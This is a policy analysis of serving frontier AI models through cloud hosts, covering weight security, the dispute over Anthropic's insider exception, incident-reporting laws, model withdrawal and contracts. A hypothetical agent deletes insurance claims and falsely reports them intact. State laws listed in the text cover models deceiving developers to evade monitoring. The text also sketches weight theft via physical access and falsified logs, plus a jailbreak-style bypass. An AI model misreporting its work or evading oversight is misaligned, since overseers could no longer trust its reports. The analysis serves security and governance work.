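According to the companies, the closed accounts on Bedrock and zero operator access for OpenAI's models there are both in use. Anthropic also has a long list of internal protections, set out in a plan that it published in October 2024 and still displays (Anthropic, 2026). It said at the time that many of the measures were already in place. Under the plan, nobody would have permanent, highly privileged access to the weights. An employee who needed access would have to give a reason, use a hardware security device and get a colleague's approval, and the access would be temporary. The plan also included planting fake weights to lure intruders and monitoring access to the real ones.

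Most of these measures govern Anthropic's own staff and systems. They could apply fairly directly where Anthropic operates Claude on a host's machines. On Bedrock, where AWS owns the accounts, Anthropic could require equivalent measures by contract but could not carry them out itself.

There is much less evidence that any lab can check a host's machines by attestation before releasing its weights. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference describes what a data centre would need for its security guarantees to hold even against someone with access to the hardware. Habryka took the paper's wording and timing as a sign that the data centres Anthropic uses did not yet meet the paper's recommendations. This is plausible, though companies also publish recommendations that they have partly carried out. AWS's data protection page describes its closed accounts in detail but does not mention any check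 by the lab.

By April 2026 Anthropic had launched what it calls "moonshot" security projects, which explore unconventional ways to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers. Because this work is still research, a buyer or regulator should not count it as protection for the weights now on Bedrock or Google Cloud.

### Yardsticks for weight security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, sets out the most widely used scale for weight security. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a lab should be able to stop at each.

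| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| **SL3** | Organised cybercrime groups, industrial spies and insiders |
| **SL4** | Leading state hacking groups in their ordinary operations |
| **SL5** | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

A host's technician who steals for money is an SL3 threat, but one recruited by a foreign intelligence service is an SL4 or SL5 threat. A lab therefore can't judge a host's security level by its firewalls alone.

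METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' safety policies and lists weight security among their shared components. Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (2025), which recommends SL2 for several dangerous capabilities and up to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI sets security requirements for two capability levels of its own, "High" and "Critical", in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (2025). Google DeepMind's targets are easier for outsiders to compare because they use RAND's scale, while outsiders have to judge OpenAI's requirements from the controls it describes.

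Protecting weights is simpler for Google DeepMind because its parent company owns the data centres and the cloud business. OpenAI and Anthropic have to meet their security targets on machines that belong to several other companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google DeepMind are among the twelve companies in METR's comparison of safety policies, so each large host has a safety policy within its corporate group. A lab that uses one of these hosts would need to know whether the host protects customers' weights to the same standard as its own.

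Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) dealt with protecting model weights in other companies' data centres more directly than its current policy does. Its ASL-3 Security Standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees, but neither state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic nor about ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic also had to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment".

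A footnote limited the promise about employees. From 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning those with lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or the ability to request temporary access. It had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 protections.

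Anthropic's reason was that theft mattered less than other dangers at that level of capability. Its main worry about biological weapons was that many people would get an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" made little difference to the risk. This is a fair argument about a company's own trusted staff, but it is less clear that it holds when other companies' staff are also close to the weights.

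### Habryka's case that Anthropic broke its own policy

In November 2025, on the day Microsoft announced that it would host Claude, Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably violating the policy. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Claude was available in many of these companies' regions, so its weights were presumably in many ordinary data centres. Habryka argued that a senior executive at one of the hosts could order a team to take the weights, and could arrange for misleading access logs or have a new server set up on a machine the team controlled. He thought a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights "without too much difficulty".

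Habryka complained that a safety policy is worth little if a company can make a specific promise and then not keep it. He did not think Anthropic had been especially reckless. He also thought a theft was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the clouds, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the hosts could extract the weights even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered that the May 2025 amendment dealt with the concern.

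Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, at first agreed that the scenario was outside the policy. He thought "insiders" naturally included people at a partner company with authorised access, and pointed to the US cybersecurity agency's definition. Habryka answered that nearly everyone he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He had expected the exception to cover 50 to 100 people, but estimated that the broader reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000.

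Habryka's reading fits the text better on this point. Anthropic attached the footnote to "internal employees" and justified the amendment by saying that few employees could steal a model. Neither passage suggests that it had Google's data centre staff in mind. But the footnote's definition, taken alone, depends on a person's access to systems and not on who employs them, which gives Karnofsky's reading some support.

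Karnofsky then narrowed his reading of "sophisticated insider", saying he had meant someone with authorised access to the weights themselves. He did not know why the footnote referred to access to systems instead. His impression was that Anthropic did consider itself required to stop partners' employees who could reach the machines but were not authorised to use the weights, and that it was well protected against them. He said he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' security.

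The two replies are hard to reconcile. If Clinton meant that the amendment removes the hosts' executives and their teams from the promise, Anthropic doesn't need to be protected against them. If Karnofsky is right about people without authorisation, Anthropic does need that protection, and its compliance depends on technical facts it has not made public. Both could be true if the executives have authorised access to Claude's weights, but that would be surprising, since some of them run competing AI businesses.

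The exception could also weaken Anthropic's protection against outsiders. Another commenter pointed out that criminals typically get in by hacking an insider and using that person's access. A company that does not defend against its most privileged insiders may therefore struggle to stop criminals who steal one of those insiders' passwords. If the exception includes people at three hosts, criminals have more accounts to target.

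The technical dispute arises partly because the two sides have different attackers in mind. The commenter who defended AWS argued that physical access to a server doesn't give anyone access to the data on it, and NCC Group's review supports this for an individual employee. Habryka was worried about a cloud company that had decided to attack its own customer. He also thought that a moderately skilled team with free access to the hardware could read the weights from a typical rack. NCC Group's findings, as quoted in the discussion, do not settle whether it could.

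Habryka also suspected that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's, so that ordinary attackers might succeed there, but said he was "really not confident" of this. The federal review of the stolen Microsoft signing key gives some reason for concern about Microsoft's security culture in 2023, but provides little evidence about the physical security of the machines that run Claude.

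### What the later policy changed

Habryka had suggested adding an explicit exception for the large cloud companies, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify this. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the current text includes none of these changes.

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) listed by Anthropic (2026) on 2 December was version 3.4, which took effect in July. It no longer contains the list of attackers, the footnote or the clause on third-party environments. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" but no longer specifies which attackers those protections must stop. The closest the policy comes to a rule about hosts is requiring the officer in charge of it to review "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships) for consistency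 with this policy". Because the policy contains less about hosts than it did in 2025, the officer has less to check those contracts against.

The new wording on insiders is more ambitious, but it applies to a different case, when AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic thinks a developer should then be able to show that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. The controls would extend to the chief executive. Anthropic also recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 at this stage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the February version for protecting against insiders and naming SL4.

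In the current version, however, Anthropic lists both among its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to complete the moonshot projects, log all critical AI development work and search those logs for signs of misconduct. Similarly, for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, it recommends security roughly at SL4 for the industry but commits itself only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

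Under the recommendations, companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, a lab could follow the recommendations without protecting its weights from these hosts. This makes some sense if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, since a careful competitor with stolen weights is less dangerous than a terrorist. But it would not address commercial theft, the risk Habryka described.

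Anthropic's Risk Reports could provide clearer answers. Anthropic now publishes them every three to six months, and they must describe its security measures and how well those measures work. However, Anthropic may redact details about organisations it works with, and contracts with third parties are one accepted reason. An outside reviewer must see the redacted parts if the report covers a model that has reached the automated-research threshold and the redactions matter to the overall assessment of risk. The reviewer must also see them if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic must brief regularly on these reports, requests a review. Anthropic says it also describes how it protects weights in a separate framework that it publishes under California law.

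Habryka's question therefore remains unanswered, and it is now harder to turn into an accusation because outsiders no longer have the specific promise they could compare with the facts in 2025. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that such policies were meant to work partly because falling short of them would be embarrassing. That requires wording precise enough for outsiders to recognise a failure. During the argument, Karnofsky had concluded that the old policy was probably too detailed, because nobody can know years ahead which measures will matter. He may be right about the measures, but a list of the attackers a lab intends to stop would go out of date much more slowly. Anthropic could say whether its hosts are on that list without revealing anything useful to a thief.

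### Partners, investors and rivals

The hosts have good reasons to protect the labs' weights. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. A host that let a thief take a model would damage its own investment and lose a product that brings customers to its cloud. The theft would also make other customers, such as banks, worry about the security of their own files.

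The companies that host the weights also sell their own models. Habryka imagined that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, and that its executives thought stealing Claude would make them 10% more likely to have it, with a 10% chance of getting caught. If the first 10% means ten percentage points, the expected gain is 3% of the company's value, so the theft would be profitable on average unless getting caught cost Microsoft more than 30% of its value.

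Max Hodak, an entrepreneur who debated the point with him, replied that executives would not treat this as an ordinary business decision, because they would be committing a felony and could go to prison. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks. The example shows that large companies sometimes commit serious fraud, but Volkswagen was deceiving regulators about its own cars, while a host would be stealing from a partner in which it owned a stake. The host would also have to explain to its own researchers where a suddenly excellent model had come from.

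Theft by one employee, for money or under pressure from a government, seems more likely than theft ordered by the host's chief executive. Zero operator access and two-person approval are well suited to stopping a lone employee. Both cost money and make faults slower to fix, so a host has to decide how much expense and delay to accept to protect another company's property. A lab can push for more protection by withholding its newest model until the host agrees. OpenAI and Anthropic each have three large hosts to choose from, which strengthens their bargaining position, but every host they add holds more copies of the weights that could be stolen.

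If a model's weights were stolen, the lab would lose much of its advantage over competitors, and the host would lose business and perhaps part of its investment. The theft could also harm people outside both companies, for example if someone used the model to break into hospitals. Because neither company would bear all of these losses, both have a commercial reason to spend less on security than the public would want, even if each is honest and competent.

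Habryka also raised the opposing argument that weak security might have benefits. A company that expects rivals to steal its model has less reason to spend $100 billion training it, which could slow the race between labs. Other countries could also examine stolen weights to see whether a secretive lab had built something dangerous. He called this "a terrible solution to auditing" and was unsure whether a better one would arrive in time. The argument is weakest for a model like Mythos 5, because a criminal group that obtained the weights could immediately start using them for attacks.

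## Responding to incidents and reporting them

If a thief copies a model's weights from a host's data centre, the host will probably be the first to find out. The same is true of most misuse on a host-operated service. But the main laws on reporting AI incidents require the lab to report them, and the lab's deadline generally starts only when the lab finds out. A host that waits a week before telling the lab can therefore delay a report to the government by a week without anyone breaking these laws.

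### Four kinds of incident

A customer may misuse the model, a thief may use an honest customer's credentials or copy the weights, or the model itself may behave dangerously because of a fault in its training or safeguards. The table shows who can take each step on a host-operated service such as Bedrock, though a private contract could change some entries.

| Step | Customer misuses the model | Thief uses a customer's credentials | Thief copies the weights | Model behaves dangerously or its safeguards fail |
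|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | Host, from traffic | Customer or host, from odd usage or bills | Host, from access logs | Customer, host, lab or outside researchers |
| **Containment** | Host suspends the account; the lab has to ask | Customer or host cancels the key | Host isolates its systems; the lab has to ask | Host blocks the model; the lab has to ask |
| **Notice** | Host tells the lab and, if necessary, the police | Host and customer tell each other | Host tells the lab, which warns its other hosts | Whoever finds the fault tells the lab, which tells every host |
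| **Investigation** | Host has any stored traffic; the lab knows the model | Customer has login records; host has account activity | Host has the logs; the lab has to ask for them | Lab can test the model but may need prompts from the customer or host |
| **Repair** | Host closes linked accounts; lab improves its classifiers | Customer replaces its keys | Host closes the route; nobody can recall the copy | Lab makes the fix; each host installs it |

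When the customer is the offender, the host should at first act without warning them. If AWS discovers that the criminal group from the earlier example is using Claude to write malware, an email asking for an explanation would tip the group off. AWS would do better to preserve its records, suspend the account and then tell Anthropic, which could look for the same group on the services it operates. With an older Claude model, investigators would have only classifier results and billing records.

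Stolen credentials are easier to deal with because the customer wants to help. If a thief has one of the insurer's keys, cancelling that key stops the thief and keeps the claims assistant running, whereas suspending the whole account would stop both. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic can refuse the thief's requests but can't cancel the AWS key, which the thief could keep using on other AWS services. The insurer has to find out whether the thief read any claim files, because if so it might have to notify policyholders. Anthropic handles breach notices for covered models under each organisation's agreement, so two victims of the same breach could hear about it at different times.

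After a theft of weights, the host would be investigating its own failure, as Microsoft did after Storm-0558, and the lab would depend on the host for evidence. Before any incident, the lab therefore needs a contractual right to see the logs or send in an outside investigator. The lab would also have to do work that the host can't, such as replacing the keys that protect its other copies of the weights and telling defenders what the stolen model is capable of.

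Responding to dangerous behaviour by the model depends most on the lab's expertise. Suppose the insurer asks an AI agent to tidy its files, and the agent deletes several hundred claims and reports that they are intact. The insurer sees the damage. AWS may be able to check whether other customers' agents have done the same, if it has kept their traffic. Anthropic can try to reproduce the behaviour on its own copy, but it needs the prompts, the agent's tools and the exact version of the model, which it can get most quickly from the insurer. If the cause is in the weights, the fault exists on every platform that serves the model, so blocking it on Bedrock would contain only part of the problem.

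### An owner for each step

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) published an AI Incident Response Framework in October 2025, according to its *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026). CoSAI's shared-responsibility framework also covers incident response. CoSAI warns that when an incident involves several layers of an AI system, the first assessment stalls unless someone has explicitly assigned owners for detection, containment and repair.

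The coalition says the host should provide "platform-level incident notification" and agree in advance how long its part of a response may take. It says the lab should publish the model's vulnerabilities and keep that information up to date, and the organisation using the system should have an incident plan and review each incident afterwards. A customer could use these duties to write a contact list with a named person and a time limit for each step.

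The coalition's list doesn't name the lab among the parties a host must notify, and it leaves the contract to set how many hours the host has to give notice. A host could therefore promptly notify every customer of a fault on its platform without telling the lab.

### Who has to report, and to whom

Three US states have passed similar laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

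In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets specific deadlines for these reports. The code is voluntary, and a lab may show that it complies with the Act in other ways. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules, including by recalling models, since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

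| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | The developer that trained the model | The developer that trained the model | The developer that trained the model | The model's provider, if it has signed |
| **When the clock starts** | The developer discovers the incident | "A determination" that it occurred, or the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief | The provider becomes aware of its model's involvement |
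| **Usual deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Imminent risk of death or serious injury** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| **Who receives the report** | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
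| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None in the code itself |

In an emergency, a developer covered by the state laws must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the danger. The fines for failing to report apply only to large developers, meaning those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

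A host doesn't become a frontier developer by running someone else's model. All three states define a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. AWS didn't train Claude, so it has no duty under these laws to report an incident involving Claude on Bedrock. A host that trains large models may be a frontier developer, but its reporting duty covers only "its frontier models". The case would be less clear if a host substantially retrained a lab's model, because the computing total includes later fine-tuning.

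New York and Illinois each have one looser clause, on registration. Both states require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* penalizes "any person" who does these things without a current statement, and Illinois uses the same words. The more convincing reading is that the penalties apply only to large developers, because only they have to file, but the clause read alone could include AWS, which operates Claude. Neither reading would require AWS to report incidents.

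The answer is similar in Europe. The EU AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act defines a provider mainly as the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Anthropic is therefore the provider when AWS sells Claude under Anthropic's name. A host that sold a lab's model under its own brand would be more likely to count as the provider.

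Customers may also have to report incidents, because Article 73 of the Act has separate reporting rules for certain AI systems built on models. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 gave the AI Office sole oversight of AI systems when the same company or group makes both the model and the system, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The insurer's claims assistant falls outside this rule because the insurer built it on another company's model. A serious failure could therefore involve the AI Office for the model and a national authority for the assistant.

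### What counts as an incident

The state laws cover few of the incidents that hosts deal with. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or modification of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one of three specified ways
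- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The three ways are expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. This definition excludes phishing by a criminal who writes each email with a model's help, no matter how many people lose their savings.

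If someone stole the weights of Mythos 5 from a host and nobody had yet been hurt, the theft would not be a critical safety incident in any of the three states, and Anthropic would not have to report it there. The EU code treats theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and would give Anthropic five days to report it. Most of the incidents the states list count only once they have caused harm, so the 24-hour deadline is less useful than it looks.

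The fourth category fits host-operated services badly. It covers a model that deceives "the frontier developer" to defeat that developer's monitoring. On Bedrock, AWS does the monitoring, so on a literal reading, a model that deceived only AWS would not trigger a report. A court might still treat AWS's checks as part of Anthropic's controls, especially where Anthropic requires them.

The EU code covers more incidents. The deadline for reporting is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The provider must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model directly or indirectly led to the harm. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents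 among the questions the code leaves unanswered.

### A timeline in which the host knows first

Suppose a customer on a host's platform uses an AI agent to attack a logistics company that operates in the United States and Europe. The agent works without meaningful human oversight and causes $1.2 billion in damage. Journalists cover the attack but don't know which model the attacker used.

At 9 am on Tuesday 2 February 2027 (day 0), a reviewer at the host connects the attack to the customer's account. The host suspends the account and investigates for six days. At 9 am on Monday 8 February (day 6), it tells the lab and sends enough evidence to show that the lab's model was involved.

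The second column of the table gives the lab's deadlines in this case. The third shows what they would be if a contract required the host to tell the lab within 24 hours, and the fourth shows what they would be if the law treated the host's knowledge as the lab's. The dates are not adjusted for time zones or for any rule that extends a deadline falling on a weekend.

| Rule | Lab learns on day 6 | Lab learns on day 1, under a 24-hour notice clause | Clock starts on day 0, when the host knows |
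|---|---|---|---|
| **New York and Illinois: 72 hours** | Thursday 11 February, 9 am | Saturday 6 February, 9 am | Friday 5 February, 9 am |
| **EU code, cyberattack: 5 days** | Saturday 13 February | Monday 8 February | Sunday 7 February |
| **California: 15 days** | Tuesday 23 February | Thursday 18 February | Wednesday 17 February |
| **If lives are in imminent danger, all three states: 24 hours** | Tuesday 9 February, 9 am | Thursday 4 February, 9 am | Wednesday 3 February, 9 am |
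| **If the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, EU code: 2 days** | Wednesday 10 February | Friday 5 February | Thursday 4 February |

On the most natural reading, the lab isn't late if it meets the dates in the second column. Illinois is clearest, because its 72 hours run from "the frontier developer learning facts". California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. The act doesn't define that word, but it most naturally refers to discovery by the developer. The EU code counts from when the signatory becomes aware.

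New York's wording is slightly more open to dispute. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) also starts the reporting period at "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", without specifying who makes it. A prosecutor could argue that the host's reviewer made that determination on day 0. But the sentence is about the developer's duty, so a court would probably count from the developer's determination.

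Someone could also argue that the host was acting as the lab's agent, so what the host knew counted as the lab's knowledge. This argument would be weak where the host monitors customers under its own rules, but stronger for Claude Fable on Bedrock, where AWS reviews traffic because Anthropic made review a condition of access. None of the laws settles the question. If the argument succeeded, the lab in the example would have missed the New York, Illinois and five-day EU deadlines by the time the host first contacted it.

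### What a 24-hour notice clause would change

With a 24-hour clause, every report would be due five days earlier. The lab would have just as long to write each one, but New York would hear about the attack by Saturday 6 February, two days before the host contacts the lab in the original timeline. The lab could also spend those five days looking for the same attacker on its own services and warning its other hosts.

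The clause would also help preserve evidence. If the lab learned of the incident on day 6 and filed its EU report on the last permitted day, its first update would be due by 13 March, four weeks after that report. Under a 30-day retention rule, by 4 March the host could delete traffic from 2 February unless someone preserved it for the investigation. The final report, due within 60 days after the lab resolves the incident, must explain the cause, including the inputs used and the outputs that led to the harm. In the recitals to the code, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters warn that such information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the signatory learns of an incident.

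A notice clause needs a workable trigger. A host whose classifiers produce thousands of false alarms a day can't tell the lab about each one within 24 hours, but a clause that lets the host wait until it has finished investigating achieves little. New York's test of "reasonable belief" would be a good starting point. The first notice could be short, listing the model and version, the kind of harm, when it happened, whether the host has preserved the records, and whom to call. The host can provide all of this without handing over a customer's prompts.

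A lab might avoid a clause requiring its cloud hosts to notify it of incidents within 24 hours, because its own reporting deadline doesn't start until it learns of an incident. That is a bad reason, and the lab has better reasons to want the clause: misuse damages its reputation, and learning about each case helps it improve its safeguards. Large developers in California must also publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them for not following their published plans. A lab that included the 24-hour notice in its plan would therefore have a legal reason to enforce the clause. Signatories to the EU code must make it easier for outside companies to report incidents to them, so a signatory that gave AWS no reporting channel would struggle to show that it had kept this commitment.

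Privacy law deals with the same problem more directly. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a data processor that discovers a breach of personal data must tell the organisation it works for "without undue delay". AI laws could put a similar duty on whoever operates a model, which would suit AWS and Google without making them responsible for how Claude was trained.

Until then, a host can report voluntarily. All three states must set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. But the state agencies must review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public, so a report from AWS could wait behind a less informative one from a lab.

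### Withdrawing or repairing a model on several clouds

A lab that finds a serious fault can stop answering requests on the services it operates. For host-operated copies, it has to ask each host. A full withdrawal would normally involve these steps:

1. The lab tells every host which versions of the model to block and whether requests already in progress may finish.
2. Each host blocks new requests in every region and through every entry point. On Bedrock, that means both `bedrock-mantle` and `bedrock-runtime`.
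3. The operators stop batch jobs and agents that are still running. An agent halfway through moving a customer's files may leave them in two places, so an immediate stop can cause damage of its own.
4. Customers switch to another model. If the insurer has never tested its claims assistant with one, it may have to take the assistant offline.
5. The lab and the host decide what to do with the weights. Blocking a model leaves its weights on the host's machines, where investigators may need them and thieves can still look for them.

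A repair can take longer than a withdrawal. The lab can send out a new classifier as a relatively small update, although each host still has to install it. If the fault is in the weights, the lab has to deliver a new model, and the host has to test it and copy it to every region. Customers then need time to check that their software still works, and the host may run both versions in the meantime. The repair isn't complete until the host removes the old one.

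Attackers can use a bypass on whichever platform is slowest to install the fix. If Anthropic published the details as soon as it had fixed its own service, anyone with an account on an unpatched host could use them. Software companies often avoid this problem by agreeing not to publish details before a set date, and labs and hosts could do the same.

### The June 2026 interruption

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best public example of models being withdrawn across clouds. The US government's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and had AWS do the same on Bedrock.

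Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) does not name the agency or officials responsible. It says the government's letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. The government had described a possible bypass only verbally, and the bypass essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

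Anthropic complied but disagreed with the decision. It argued that if every developer had to recall a widely used model over one narrow bypass, the leading labs would essentially have to stop all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts. The government could reply that it can't always wait for a full technical review when national security may be at stake. That reason would justify a short suspension better than one that lasted 18 days.

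Based on the published evidence, the withdrawal had the same scope on every platform. Neither Anthropic's statement nor the report of AWS's response gives the time access ended on Google Cloud or in Microsoft's Foundry, so it's unclear which platform acted fastest.

The suspension did not affect Anthropic's other models, so a customer using an older Claude model could have kept working without noticing it. On 29 June, while the restrictions were still in force, Microsoft announced that Claude was generally available in Foundry, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry*.

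The platforms differed more clearly when Fable returned, because Anthropic restored it on its own services first and on the three hosts' platforms later. Microsoft's customers had to wait even though Anthropic itself runs Claude in Foundry, so a lab may not be able to restore a model immediately even on a service it operates. By November, Anthropic listed Fable 5 as generally available again on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry.

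A narrower suspension would have required knowing each user's nationality, which usually only the customer could find out. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. For the insurer, that could mean checking every claims clerk's citizenship in case of a similar order, a heavy burden for a rare event. Having a second model ready would be cheaper and would also help in an ordinary outage.

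### How labs and hosts share information about threats

The reporting laws get information to governments but do little to pass it between companies. California exempts incident reports from public records requests but may forward them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York may forward reports it receives to other government bodies. If Anthropic reported an attack that began on its own service, neither law would require anyone to tell AWS.

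The states will publish anonymised incident summaries, with the first due from California on 1 January 2027, New York a year later and Illinois in 2029. These summaries may show legislators which kinds of incident are becoming more common, but they will come too late to help a host stop an attacker who changes accounts every week.

Labs and hosts have to make their own arrangements for sharing information about threats. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The recitals to the EU code also mention agreements to share information with licensees and with companies that build on a model. Anthropic's public threat reports can't safely describe a bypass that still works, because attackers can read them too.

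Developers and cloud hosts can share attack methods more easily than customers' names. If OpenAI discovered a new way around its safeguards, it could send AWS and Microsoft a description and some artificial examples, without any customer's prompts. Each host could test its filters against the method and tell OpenAI how often the method had appeared on its platform. This reply would be the most useful part of the exchange for OpenAI, which would not otherwise know whether attackers had already moved to those platforms.

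Customer names are harder to share because the customers may be innocent, and because hosts compete with one another and sometimes with the labs. A host could start by sharing only the names on accounts it has suspended for serious misuse, along with the reason, and giving those customers a way to appeal. This would still miss an attacker whose activity looks minor on each platform.

The June episode also shows that a host's findings can reach the lab indirectly. Amazon's researchers found the bypass, yet on 12 June Anthropic was still working out which finding had prompted the government's order. Anthropic's statement gives no date for when it first saw the researchers' work, so Amazon may have told it earlier. A rule requiring a host's researchers to send such findings to the lab immediately, even if they also inform the government, would let the lab start a repair before an order arrives.

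## Contracts, liability and who pays

The published contracts leave most of the cost of an incident with the customer, even if the safeguard that failed belonged to the lab or the host. The contracts don't bind outsiders, who can sue any of the companies involved, but courts have decided very little about models served through a host.

### Three agreements

The insurer from the earlier examples has two contracts when it uses Claude on Bedrock. It accepted AWS's terms when it opened its account. It also accepts Anthropic's terms by calling the model, because Anthropic is the seller, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. The insurer's staff may not have noticed this second contract. A third agreement, between Anthropic and AWS, is mostly unpublished.

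The seller isn't always the company that runs the model. AWS runs OpenAI's models on Bedrock and sells the open-weight ones itself. But AWS Marketplace's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra (Amazon Bedrock Edition)* names OpenAI as the seller, requires buyers to accept OpenAI's licence and makes all sales final. Anthropic likewise sells Claude in Microsoft's Foundry, and it had its own terms for customers who used Claude on Google's platform (Anthropic, 2024). On Azure, by contrast, Microsoft both sells and runs OpenAI's models.

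Anthropic's Bedrock terms, dated August 2025, follow the terms for its own service so closely that they refer to Anthropic API keys, which Bedrock customers don't use. They let Anthropic ask a Bedrock customer to verify its identity and its use of the model, and suspend a customer that breaks the usage policy. Anthropic would need AWS's help to exercise these rights.

The service terms that AWS (2026) updated in May allow it to share information about a customer's use of a third-party model with the lab, as long as this doesn't include the customer's content. AWS could therefore tell Anthropic that it had suspended a customer for fraud, but the terms don't require it to.

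The companies' disclosures about their agreements with each other mostly cover money and exclusivity. Amazon's annual report for 2024 says its commercial arrangement with Anthropic is mainly for the supply of cloud services, including the use of Amazon's chips. The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* put the Amazon–OpenAI partnership of February 2026 at up to $50 billion, and reported that the partnership had raised legal concerns at Microsoft over Microsoft's exclusive rights. None of this shows how quickly a host must install a new classifier, or what it would owe a lab whose weights it lost. With this much at stake, the companies have probably settled such questions privately, but a customer can't rely on promises it hasn't seen and isn't a party to.

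### Indemnities, caps and excluded losses

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss, usually when an outsider sues them. A liability cap is the most one party can owe the other. Contracts commonly exclude consequential losses, which follow from the initial damage because of the victim's particular circumstances. If a fault forces an insurer to reprocess 500 claims, the extra work is probably a direct loss. If a large client then leaves, the lost profit is probably consequential. Courts sometimes draw this line differently, so many contracts list the losses they exclude.

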